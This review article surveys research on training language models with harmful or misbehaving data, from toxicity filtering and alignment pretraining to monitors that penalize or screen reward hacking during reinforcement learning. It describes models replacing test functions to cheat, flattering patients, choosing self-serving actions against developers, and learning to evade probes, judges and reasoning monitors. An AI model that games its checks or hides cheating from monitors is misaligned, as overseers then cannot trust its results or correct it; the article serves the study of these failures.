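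Producing good sentences is easier than identifying the language. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) required only that the learner eventually produce nothing but new sentences from the true language. They proved that this is possible for every countable list of infinite languages, that is, every such list whose entries can be numbered. In the example, the learner can always output the sentence one number above the highest it has seen, without working out which sentence is harmful. If sentence 500 is harmful, the learner may output it at first, but never after a higher-numbered sentence has appeared. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) points out that the guarantee allows such early mistakes.

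This safety limits the range of what the model can produce. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proved that for most collections of languages, a model trained only on good examples cannot both avoid invalid sentences and still be able to produce every valid one. The proof covers a large class of models, including those that predict one token at a time. A model that also gets bad examples, labelled as bad, can do both for every countable collection.

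Recognizing harm is harder still. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied a detector that has to decide whether a model ever produces a false statement. They proved that a detector trained only on true statements can succeed in exactly the cases where Gold's learner can, and those are rare. A detector that sees every statement labelled true or false can always succeed. The mathematics only requires dividing sentences into good and bad, so it applies equally to harmless and harmful ones. In the example, the detector answers "no harm" until the harmful sentence appears with its label, then changes its answer once.

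In this theory, the first premise is false and the second is true for most collections, so a learner can avoid harm without being able to recognize it.

Harmful examples alone do not fully solve the problem either. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) give the learner sentences from a target language and from a harmful language that may overlap with it. The safe language consists of the target-language sentences that are not in the harmful language. They proved that for some collections no learner can identify the safe language, and that generating safe sentences is at least as hard as Gold's original problem of identifying a language from examples of it. The learner cannot be sure that a sentence from the target language is safe, because it may later appear among the harmful examples. If the target language contains every possible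 sentence, the learner has to identify the harmful language from examples of it, which is Gold's problem. Part of the difficulty may come from an additional requirement in their definition, that the learner stop generating sentences if only finitely many safe ones exist.

Theorems of this kind concern a learner that must eventually stop making mistakes altogether, whatever the order of the examples. A model that kept wrongly answering one harmful request in a million would count as a failure. The positive results can be just as far from practice. *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* shows that generation can require an infeasible number of examples even for regular languages, one of the simplest classes in computer science.

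The theory also supports unfiltered training less than it might seem to, because it assumes that bad examples are labelled. In ordinary pretraining, a threat copied from a web forum has no label, so the model is trained to imitate it like any other sentence.

### Filtering out toxic language

In an early experiment, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues tested the first two premises together (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023). They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4, a public collection of web text. For each version, they removed the documents that scored above some threshold on an automatic toxicity classifier. They measured how often each model continued a prompt with toxic text, then fine-tuned it on labelled examples of offensive language and tested how well it recognized new ones.

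The table shows changes relative to the model trained on the full dataset. The last column is the score on the hardest recognition test, a late round of DynaHate with examples written to be difficult for classifiers.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognition | Hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 84.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | 83.9 |
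| Toxicity above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | 82.8 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | 81.9 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | 75.6 |
| The least toxic | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | 85.7 |

The strictest filter halved toxic output even though it made recognition worse, which contradicts the first premise for models used straight after pretraining. The second premise holds up better, but only to a degree. On ToxiGen, another recognition test, the strictest filter lowered the score only from 91.1 to 90.2. Most of the loss in recognition came from the two DynaHate tests, so a model seems to need wide exposure mainly to recognize the hard cases.

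The smaller amount of training text is probably not the main reason for the filtered models' loss, since recognition improved when Longpre and colleagues removed more than half of the data with a filter for low-quality text.

Every model was trained on labelled examples before the recognition test, so the experiment measures how well a model can learn to recognize toxicity from such examples, not how well it recognizes toxicity without them. Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritize recognition during pretraining, because other methods can reduce toxic output afterwards.

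### Adding toxic text on purpose

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tests this advice. The researchers pretrained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, which made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They trained two models at each percentage, then tried several ways of making the output less toxic.

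One of these was steering, in which the researchers shifted the model's internal activity away from patterns associated with toxic text as it wrote. They identified these patterns in the 30 parts of the network where activity differed most clearly between toxic and harmless text. The table gives the toxicity of the output on ToxiGen prompts, from 0 to 100.

| Method applied after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
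|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The toxic text made the model worse at first but better after each of these methods. The improvement was small with supervised fine-tuning, which uses only good answers, and large with DPO, which also uses rejected ones.

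Strong steering worsened predictions of ordinary text more in the model trained on 4chan text than in the clean model. A fairer comparison is between weak steering of the 4chan-trained model and medium steering of the clean one. The 4chan-trained model was then less toxic (16.3 compared with 28.3), and its predictions worsened less.

Under steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the data, and it rose again at higher shares. With DPO, the best share was 15%. These figures come from small models with short training runs. The researchers recommend finding the share by experiment. Because the amount of clean text stayed the same, the models with 4chan text also trained on more text overall.

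The clean model recognized toxicity nearly as well as the model trained with 25% 4chan text. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activity of each of the network's 384 attention heads, and on average these classifiers were only about one percentage point less accurate in the clean model. The two models differed more in the number of heads whose classifiers were very accurate, which are the heads that steering uses.

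The proposed explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions of activity, so some concepts overlap. In a toy network, a rare pattern overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity overlaps with unrelated concepts, pushing the model away from it also disrupts those concepts. On this account, toxic training examples mainly make toxicity easier to remove without disrupting other concepts.

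The benefit extended to deliberate attacks, but it was smaller. One automated attack searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, it succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the model trained on 10% 4chan text.

### Rewritten text, refusals and tags

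The third premise doesn't account for later training, when developers usually show a model harmful requests together with refusals. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested whether this is enough for a filtered model. They scored web documents from 0 (safest) to 5 (most harmful) and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. They then fine-tuned all the models in similar ways, including on refusals.

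At that point, every model Maini and colleagues compared refused nearly all harmful requests. To see how well the refusals lasted, they trained the models further on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and repeated the tests. From the third row on, each row adds something to the one above it.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All documents | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
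| Plus rewritten documents with scores of 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on documents with scores of 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus texts explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Plus tags that mark unsafe text | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that filtering alone made the model less safe because it never saw unsafe patterns. That is a reasonable reading of the first two rows, but the difference is only five percentage points, and filtering also removed everything else in the deleted documents.

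The later rows do not isolate the effect of seeing harmful text. The rewritten documents also explain the risks of what they describe, and the refusals demonstrate the desired behaviour. A model pretrained on refusals might refuse more reliably even if it had never seen a harmful document.

Tagging adds a special marker at random positions in unsafe text during pretraining. When the finished model writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. When tags were introduced only during fine-tuning, the success rate was about 30% after the mathematics training, so most of the benefit depended on using them in pretraining.

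Tests by Li and colleagues suggest that this protection is limited. They trained the published SafeLM model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. It then complied with more than 75% of harmful requests in their test, and with more than 60% even when they used SafeBeam.

### Refusing an unfamiliar subject

A model may not need examples of a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using models whose training data they had filtered to remove medical knowledge.

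They first trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to separate medical from non-medical words. The classifiers did only slightly worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

Next they taught 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions that people commonly search for, while answering ordinary requests from a general set called Alpaca. On new questions, the results depended on the filter:

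- The model trained without medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests.
- The model that had seen medical tokens as context, but had not trained to predict them, refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model.
- The model trained without medical documents generalized poorly. It refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

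Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the filtered model learns to separate words it has trained on from words it has not. This is much easier than judging whether a sentence is toxic, because toxic sentences consist largely of familiar words. Their explanation may also account for why document filtering did poorly. The documents it keeps still contain stray medical words, which could make familiar and unfamiliar words harder to separate.

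In a further test that supports this account, the researchers trained classifiers to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease, both of which the filter had removed. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one. They can recognize that a question is about medicine but are poor at telling one kind of medical question from another. A developer who wanted a model to answer harmless questions about viruses and refuse dangerous ones could not rely only on the model's unfamiliarity with the subject.

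The test also does not show how such a model treats harmless subjects that are rare in its training data. If it refuses whatever is unfamiliar, it may refuse questions about an obscure language or craft. Rathi and Radford compared medicine only with general requests, most of which would be familiar.

### Text about how AI systems behave

An AI system might deceive its developers or try to avoid being switched off. Such behaviour has little to do with toxic words or dangerous facts, but web text includes many stories and articles in which AI systems behave this way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model trained on such text imitates these AI systems.

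They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One used ordinary web text. For another they removed most discussion of AI, which was 9.3% of the text in the main phase. For the other two they kept the web text and added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave either badly or well.

The test consisted of 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own interests at the expense of its developers' wishes. In one situation, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to its own goals. Each model was told that it was an AI assistant, and the table shows how often it chose the bad action. Choosing at random would give 50%.

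| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering left the model with almost no knowledge of AI misconduct, and it chose misconduct less often, which is further evidence against the first premise. But adding examples of good conduct helped much more, even though the bad examples stayed in the data. When Tice and colleagues combined the two methods, the result was about the same as adding good examples alone.

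The invented documents were written to match the situations in the first column, so a low score there could result from training on similar cases. The second column is better evidence because none of the documents covered the situations there.

Tice and colleagues suggest that the documents work partly because many of them show an AI considering the bad action and deciding against it. The filtered model had no such examples. The experiment does not test this explanation, since it has no version where the AI in the documents behaves well without considering the bad action.

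The difference remained after fine-tuning and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with added bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, much like the models trained on 4chan text. Adding good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining also worked. After fine-tuning and DPO, that model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had them throughout.

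Adding the good examples lowered the average score on seven general tests by two to four percentage points. The models were too weak for realistic tests, so the results show which of two options they choose, but not what they would do over a long task. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

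### Safety verdicts in the training text

Li and colleagues' method adds a safety verdict after each segment of pretraining text. Besides the invented medical world, they tested it on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, using a small safety classifier to produce the verdicts.

One comparison relevant to the second premise involved two models that learned to write verdicts during fine-tuning, only one of which had also practised on pretraining text. The model with that practice recognized 91.2% of unsafe answers, while the other recognized 80.4%. The model with the practice also raised more false alarms. About five of every 100 answers it flagged were harmless, compared with about two for the other model.

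Fine-tuning therefore taught most of the skill, and pretraining improved it by showing the model a wider range of cases. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. The model with pretraining verdicts was better at every size, but the gap shrank quickly as the models grew. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn what counts as harmful, which would make the second premise less important for the largest models. The models tested were too small to be sure of this.

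The verdicts also made the model harder to corrupt, as long as the developer controlled its training and prompt. Li and colleagues assumed that outsiders could submit training data, but that the developer would add about 30 of its own safety examples and prompt the model to begin with a verdict. After training on harmful answers, the model complied with 7% of harmful requests. Without the two precautions, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out, it complied with 79.5%.

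### Why the results differ

Three things seem to explain most of the disagreement. One is whether a judgement comes with the harmful text. Li and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, using an invented medical world. They trained one model on filtered text alone and another on the same text with verdicts added. Attacks succeeded much less often against the model trained with verdicts, and the improvement cannot have come from restoring the removed text.

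Judgements about what is harmful can also come after a model has trained on the harmful text. The 4chan posts had no labels, and they made the model more toxic until the researchers used labelled examples to steer it. This may not take many labelled examples. In earlier work, *The CRINGE Loss*, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained dialogue models on examples of what not to say, and found that relatively little of this data could reduce problems that remain after training on very large amounts of good text.

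The value of filtering also depends on later training. For a model used straight after pretraining, filtering reduced both toxic output and bad choices by AI assistants. Exposure to toxic text helped only when developers further trained or steered the model, and it helped most with methods that push against bad output. A developer who plans to publish a pretrained model without further training therefore has more reason to filter toxic text than one who plans to use DPO.

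The kind of harm matters most when the training text includes a judgement of it, as the conflicting results for rewritten text show. In Maini and colleagues' tests, adding rewritten versions of unsafe documents reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 43.8% to 33.6%. In the invented medical world, rewriting left the model less safe than filtering did. Attackers who wrote the start of the answer succeeded 43.0% of the time after rewriting and 30.6% after filtering. Harmless fine-tuning raised those rates to 62.0% and 43.2%.

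This is probably because the harm in the medical world consists of facts. A sentence that warns against using the compound that causes heart failure still reveals which compound it is. Insults and threats need no precise knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues argue, so a text that describes them with a warning reveals little.

A model can learn a fact from training that penalizes it for stating that fact. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, showed passwords to a 160-million-parameter model only in examples that trained it not to output them. In one specially designed setup, the model still guessed the passwords 13% more often than chance. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for a password or a weapon recipe without including the secret itself in the examples.

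## Discarding or penalizing misbehaviour caught during reinforcement learning

A language model generates its own training data during reinforcement learning, so developers can't clean that data in advance. They can run a monitor, a program that flags suspect answers as the model produces them. They then either subtract points from the flagged answers' reward or use screening, which filters the flagged answers out of the next update at every step.

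Most experiments on whether to discard or penalize misbehaviour concern reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Wong, Engels and Nanda made the most direct comparison in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) and in a smaller set of experiments published in December 2025. In both, they trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to solve programming problems.

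### How one group of answers changes the model

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem from the model. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 points for compiling. Suppose the model writes eight answers that compile. Two solve the problem, four are wrong, and two cheat by disabling the tests, so they also get the full 3.5 points. The table shows each answer's advantage with no monitor, with both cheating answers dropped, and with a penalty of 3 or 6 points for cheating.

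| Answer | Number | No monitor | Dropped | 3-point penalty | 6-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | +1.00 | +1.41 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Wrong | 4 | −1.00 | −0.71 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Cheating | 2 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.41 |

Without a monitor, training reinforces cheating as much as solving the problem. If the monitor drops the cheating answers, the update excludes them, and their probability changes only indirectly as other answers become more or less likely. A 3-point penalty treats cheating like an honest wrong answer, while a 6-point penalty makes cheating less likely without pushing honest failures up or down.

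The monitor's mistakes matter most on problems that the model cannot solve. Suppose six answers are wrong and two cheat. If the monitor catches both cheating answers, dropping them or taking 3 points from each leaves every reward at 0.5, so the model learns nothing from the group. If the monitor misses one, that answer has an advantage of 2.45 with dropping and 2.65 with the penalty. The caught answer gets only 0 with dropping and −0.38 with the penalty, so overall the model learns to cheat.

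The monitor can also flag an honest, correct answer. Penalizing that answer does more harm than discarding it, as with harmless sentences in pretraining.

### The December 2025 comparison

The problem statements mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but not that the model could replace the real tests by writing its own function with that name. The original model did this or tried to in 0.09% of answers. In every unmonitored run, the model found the loophole, usually within 80 to 100 training steps. After training, it cheated on 79% of test problems and solved another 14% but still replaced the tests.

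The researchers tried four monitors:

- perfect labels, based on the real tests
- the same labels with some flipped at random, so that they were 90% or 70% accurate
- a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity
- a judge, in this case another language model

They trained three models for each combination of monitor and method, and counted a run as hacked if cheating answers came to outnumber correct ones.

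| Monitor | Penalty of 3 points | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Randomly flipped labels | 15% cheating on average at 90% accuracy, with one run hacked | Less effective than the penalty |
| Probe | 0% cheating, no run hacked | One run hacked |
| Judge | No run above 20% cheating | Two runs hacked |

Penalties suppressed cheating better than screening did. Across all monitors, four screening runs ended with more than 20% cheating, compared with one penalty run. But each setting had three runs, and most runs either had very little cheating or rose to between 40% and 60%, so a single bad run changes the average a great deal.

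At equal monitor accuracy, screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalized ones (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3), probably because false alarms do more harm under a penalty. With perfect labels, both methods produced models that solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, and the researchers could not explain why. With the judge, whose accuracy fell to about 50% during training, both methods clearly hurt learning.

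The two methods also failed for different reasons. In one screening run, the probe came to flag more than half of the answers, so few were left to learn from, and the cheating answers it missed dominated each update. In the failed penalty run, the penalty was too small for the monitor's error rate. If the monitor misses one cheating answer in ten, cheating earns an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points, more than the 0.5 points for an honest wrong answer. A 4-point penalty would lower the average to −0.1, but it would also take more points from honest answers flagged by mistake.

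### What ten runs changed

For the 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues repeated the coding experiments with ten runs per setting and twice as many training steps. Both methods did worse. Screening with perfect labels, which had almost eliminated cheating before, failed in four of ten runs, and penalties from a probe or a judge failed in most. The models trained with the judge were only slightly better at programming than before training, and those trained with the probe were slightly worse.

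The 2026 monitors were also less specialized. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of cheating at the same kind of programming problem. The main 2026 probe was trained on general examples of deception and flattery, and the judge's instructions described reward hacking without mentioning this loophole. A developer who has not yet discovered a particular hack would have to rely on general monitors like these. A probe that Wong and colleagues trained on cheating answers from three unmonitored runs again suppressed the behaviour, but collecting such examples for every hack would be impractical in most large training runs.

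Missed cases alone explain part of the failure. In advance tests, the general probe caught 51% of cheating answers and wrongly flagged 9.6% of the others. At these rates, cheating earns about 1.97 points on average. An honest attempt earns about 1.26 if the model can solve 35% of the problems, roughly its success rate when cheating began to rise rapidly. Training therefore favoured cheating even if the model never learned anything about the probe.

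Larger penalties and more sensitive monitors suppressed more cheating, while light or infrequent penalties did nothing to stop it. But when the maximum penalty was 6 points and the penalty scaled with the probe's score, four runs in ten collapsed. The probe penalized even honest answers somewhat, so useless answers with low probe scores earned more reward, and the model learned to produce them.

Easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor. Without one, all ten runs hacked on the standard problems, of which the model could initially solve 20%. On a set where it could initially solve 49%, six runs hacked, and they started about 70 steps later. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found a similar pattern in two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which could edit their tests. Both models tried to cheat at first but failed because they wrote tests that their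 own solutions could not pass. They went back to honest attempts, but these rarely earned reward, and the models then returned to cheating and succeeded. With easier problems, Phi never returned to cheating, but Llama did.

Wu and Tang also lowered the cap on how many correct answers could count in each update, from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to cheating. A monitor that wrongly discards correct answers may have a similar effect, because it removes honest answers along with the misbehaviour.

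### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then tested what they had learned on two tasks with less obvious misbehaviour. In the first, the model answered patients' questions, each ending with a suggested diagnosis that was wrong half the time. An answer that agreed with a physician's earned 1 point, and an incorrect answer that agreed with the patient earned 0.5. The model learned to agree with patients' mistakes, although correct answers earned more.

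In the second task, the model wrote short biographies and was rewarded for the number of facts, which counted double, the share of them that were true, and the quality of the writing. Unmonitored training raised the average number of facts per biography from about 4.5 to more than 14, while the share that the checker could confirm fell from 23% to 11%.

The researchers compared simple penalties with improved set-ups that used more sensitive monitors, easier problems, and either a stronger judge that imposed penalties or a probe that screened answers. The table shows the percentage-point change in reward hacking relative to unmonitored training.

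| Task | Improved judge with penalties | Improved probe with screening |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | −23.2 | −22.4 |
| Biographies | −86.2 | −9 |

In medical advice, both improved set-ups reduced flattery to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. Accuracy did not fall with the judge, and fell by 1.2 points with the probe. The probe had wrongly flagged 48% of honest answers in earlier tests, so screening can apparently work despite many false alarms if enough good answers remain.

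Screening with the probe hardly helped with the biographies. The probe caught 68% of invented biographies in earlier tests but only about 30% of those that appeared as the hacking spread. Screening and easier subjects made the results slightly worse. The penalty from the improved judge stopped the hacking, but the checker could confirm only 32% of the model's facts, compared with 49% for a model trained without the extra weight on detail. Suppressing the misbehaviour did not fully restore what the model would have learned from a better reward.

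According to the abstract published by the International Conference on Machine Learning, reward hacking on the two tasks fell from 70–100% to 0%. In the November 2026 text, Wong and colleagues claim only that some of the methods returned it to its level before training. The biography probe justifies this weaker claim.

Results on the new tasks confirm that penalties can work when the monitor is good enough. They do not support the simple ranking that the 2025 results suggested, because whether discarding or penalizing worked better depended on the monitor. The improved set-ups also changed several things at once, so comparing the two columns also means comparing a judge with a probe.

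### Learning to get past the monitor

A penalty encourages any change that stops the monitor from flagging an answer. The model can stop cheating or cheat in a way that the monitor misses, and on problems it cannot solve, undetected cheating earns more reward.

Comparing real monitors with randomly flipped labels helps separate learned evasion from ordinary mistakes, because random errors have no pattern for the model to exploit. Wong and colleagues found that randomly flipped labels with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Yet with random labels at 70% accuracy, cheating still has a higher average reward than honest work, by about the same margin as with the general probe. The pattern of the errors therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

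The judges became less accurate as training went on, because the model's cheating answers came to look more innocent. In the first three runs with one judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges, which were not used in that training, also became 30% to 34% less accurate on the same answers, so replacing the judge after training would not have revealed all of the cheating.

The judges' accuracy in advance tests was little guide to the results of training. Two of the judges, Qwen3 235B and the more capable GLM 5.1, had almost the same accuracy, at 86% and 85%. But the model solved 19.4% of test problems after training with penalties from GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7% after training with penalties from Qwen3 235B.

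Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have the same weakness. Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model could keep cheating and learn to leave its intention out of the reasoning. Wong and colleagues turned written reasoning off in their own experiments, so they could not measure how often this happens.

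Penalizing a model with a probe might also teach it to change its internal activity, not only its text. To test this, Wong and colleagues gave the same answers to the original model and the trained one and compared the probe's scores. In runs with a probe penalty, the model first cheated in ways that the probe already missed. Later the scores fell even for identical text, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fall was largest in and near the layer that the probe read. They conclude that the model had learned to evade the probe by changing its internal activity.

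One of the researchers behind *The Obfuscation Atlas*, an earlier study of deception probes, disputes this. On the alternative account, a model that trains on its own cheating comes to treat cheating as acceptable, so a probe for deception has less to detect. The evidence comes from follow-up tests:

- After training with no probe at all, the score on a fixed set of cheating answers still fell by 0.17. On a 20-question quiz, the model's endorsement of replacing the tests rose from 6 to 10.
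- After training with the probe penalty, the score fell by 0.25 and endorsement reached 14.
- When the critic trained the original model simply to imitate the cheating answers from the probe runs, the score fell by 0.27 and endorsement rose to 12, although no probe took part in that training.

The critic also argues that the largest change should appear in the monitored layer anyway, because the researchers chose the layer that showed deception most clearly.

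These tests make it likely that imitation of cheating explains much of the change, but it does not explain all of it. In one run that Wong and colleagues describe, a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of answers at first, and every flag was a false alarm because the model never cheated. The probe's scores still fell throughout training. Afterwards it caught 48% of cheating answers from other models, compared with 89% before. The critic's explanation cannot account for these drops, because the model had no cheating answers to train on.

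Both sides agree that developers have to retest a monitor after training against it. The run without cheating is a good reason to do so, because the model's answers gave no sign that the probe had stopped working.

Screening avoided this internal change entirely. A dropped answer has no effect on the reward comparison, so training doesn't directly teach the model what the probe flags. But cheating that the probe already missed could still spread. Screening had no benefit for judges.

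### What the remaining answers teach

The four failures with perfect labels show a different weakness of screening. An answer counted as reward hacking only if the model both replaced the tests and failed to solve the problem. The monitor removed every such answer but kept those in which the model replaced the tests and solved the problem. Like the delivery robot's lucky trips, these answers involved the dangerous action without the bad outcome.

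In the earlier group of eight, suppose that one of the two correct answers also replaced the tests without being caught. With screening, that answer's advantage is +1.41, and no other answer discourages replacing the tests. With a 3-point penalty, its advantage is +1.73, but the two cheating answers that were caught contribute −0.58 each, which cancels about two thirds of the encouragement. With a 6-point penalty, the net effect is to discourage replacing the tests. Wong and colleagues observed the same process in a failed run, where most of the answers that passed screening had replaced the tests or tried to.

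A stricter definition would have caught these answers. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) tested whether a tendency can survive even when every final answer is honest. GPT-4o-mini received simple coding problems, each with several tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by writing code that treated that case specially. When told to pass the tests no matter what, it wrote such code 28% of the time.

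The researchers kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand and trained the model on them without the instructions. The model cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. The increase was nearly as large as after ordinary training on only cheating solutions. When the researchers left the instructions in place during training, the same honest solutions made the model cheat less.

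The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the solutions. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. Some discussed a special case before rejecting it. With the instructions gone, the model learned to think about the tests without being asked, which is a first step towards cheating, even though it had never practised cheating itself.

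This result is a reason for caution about filters that check only the final answer, but it does not show that discarding bad samples usually backfires. The increase depended on removing the instructions, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses the same prompt to generate an answer and to train on it. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning on a small dataset. Azarbal and colleagues say the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack their rewards today.

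They also considered a stranger explanation, subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Those researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and then had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded every sequence that contained anything else. A "student" model trained on the remaining sequences sometimes came to favour the same animal. A filter that looks for references to cats could not have prevented this, because the training data contained only numbers.

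Subliminal learning requires the teacher and the student to share a starting model. To test whether it explained the cheating, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Removing the instructions still led to more cheating than leaving them in, so subliminal learning cannot be the whole explanation. The effect of removing them was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal learning may have contributed there.

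Reinforcement learning always meets the condition, because the model learns from its own recent answers. Subliminal learning could therefore be a problem for screening, but Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give reasons to doubt that it is a large one. They studied models that anyone can download, mainly Qwen2.5-7B, and found the effect only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the model and training a small addition to it. The effect weakened when the addition was too small or too large and disappeared when they trained the whole model.

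The effect also depended on the prompt. The original Qwen model named wolves as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time with the same system prompt as in training, but 12.9% with no system prompt. There was no effect for dolphins, and none at all in Llama 3.1. Nief and colleagues could not examine OpenAI's models, where the original study had found the effect reliably, because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

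Wong and colleagues trained with LoRA too, so their experiments met two of the conditions for subliminal learning. They did not check for it, and the answers that replaced the tests are enough to explain their screening failures.

### Learning from wrong answers

Mathematical reasoning is a cleaner test of whether bad samples are worth keeping, because a program can check the final answer. In 2024, Setlur and colleagues found that adding incorrect solutions could improve a model as much as an eightfold increase in correct ones, as long as the training method identified the steps where a solution went wrong.

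In 2025, Zhu and colleagues trained some models only to make correct answers more likely and others only to make wrong answers less likely. The models trained only on wrong answers improved whether they had one attempt at a problem or as many as 256, and they often did as well as models trained with standard methods that use both kinds of answer. Training only on correct answers improved accuracy on a single attempt, but it made the answers less varied, so the models solved fewer problems when they had many attempts.

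Training a model to give some text a lower probability can damage the model, as unlikelihood training showed. It probably did less harm here because the wrong answers came from the model itself. When training lowers the probability of a mistaken step, much of that probability moves to other steps that were already likely, and some of those are correct. This works only if the model has a reasonable alternative, and Qwen3-4B often had none on programming problems it could not solve.

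How the penalty is calculated still matters. Wong and colleagues point to a known flaw in GRPO, which divides the penalty for a wrong answer evenly among its tokens. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty given to each token in a 100-token one, so training can favour long wrong answers over short ones.
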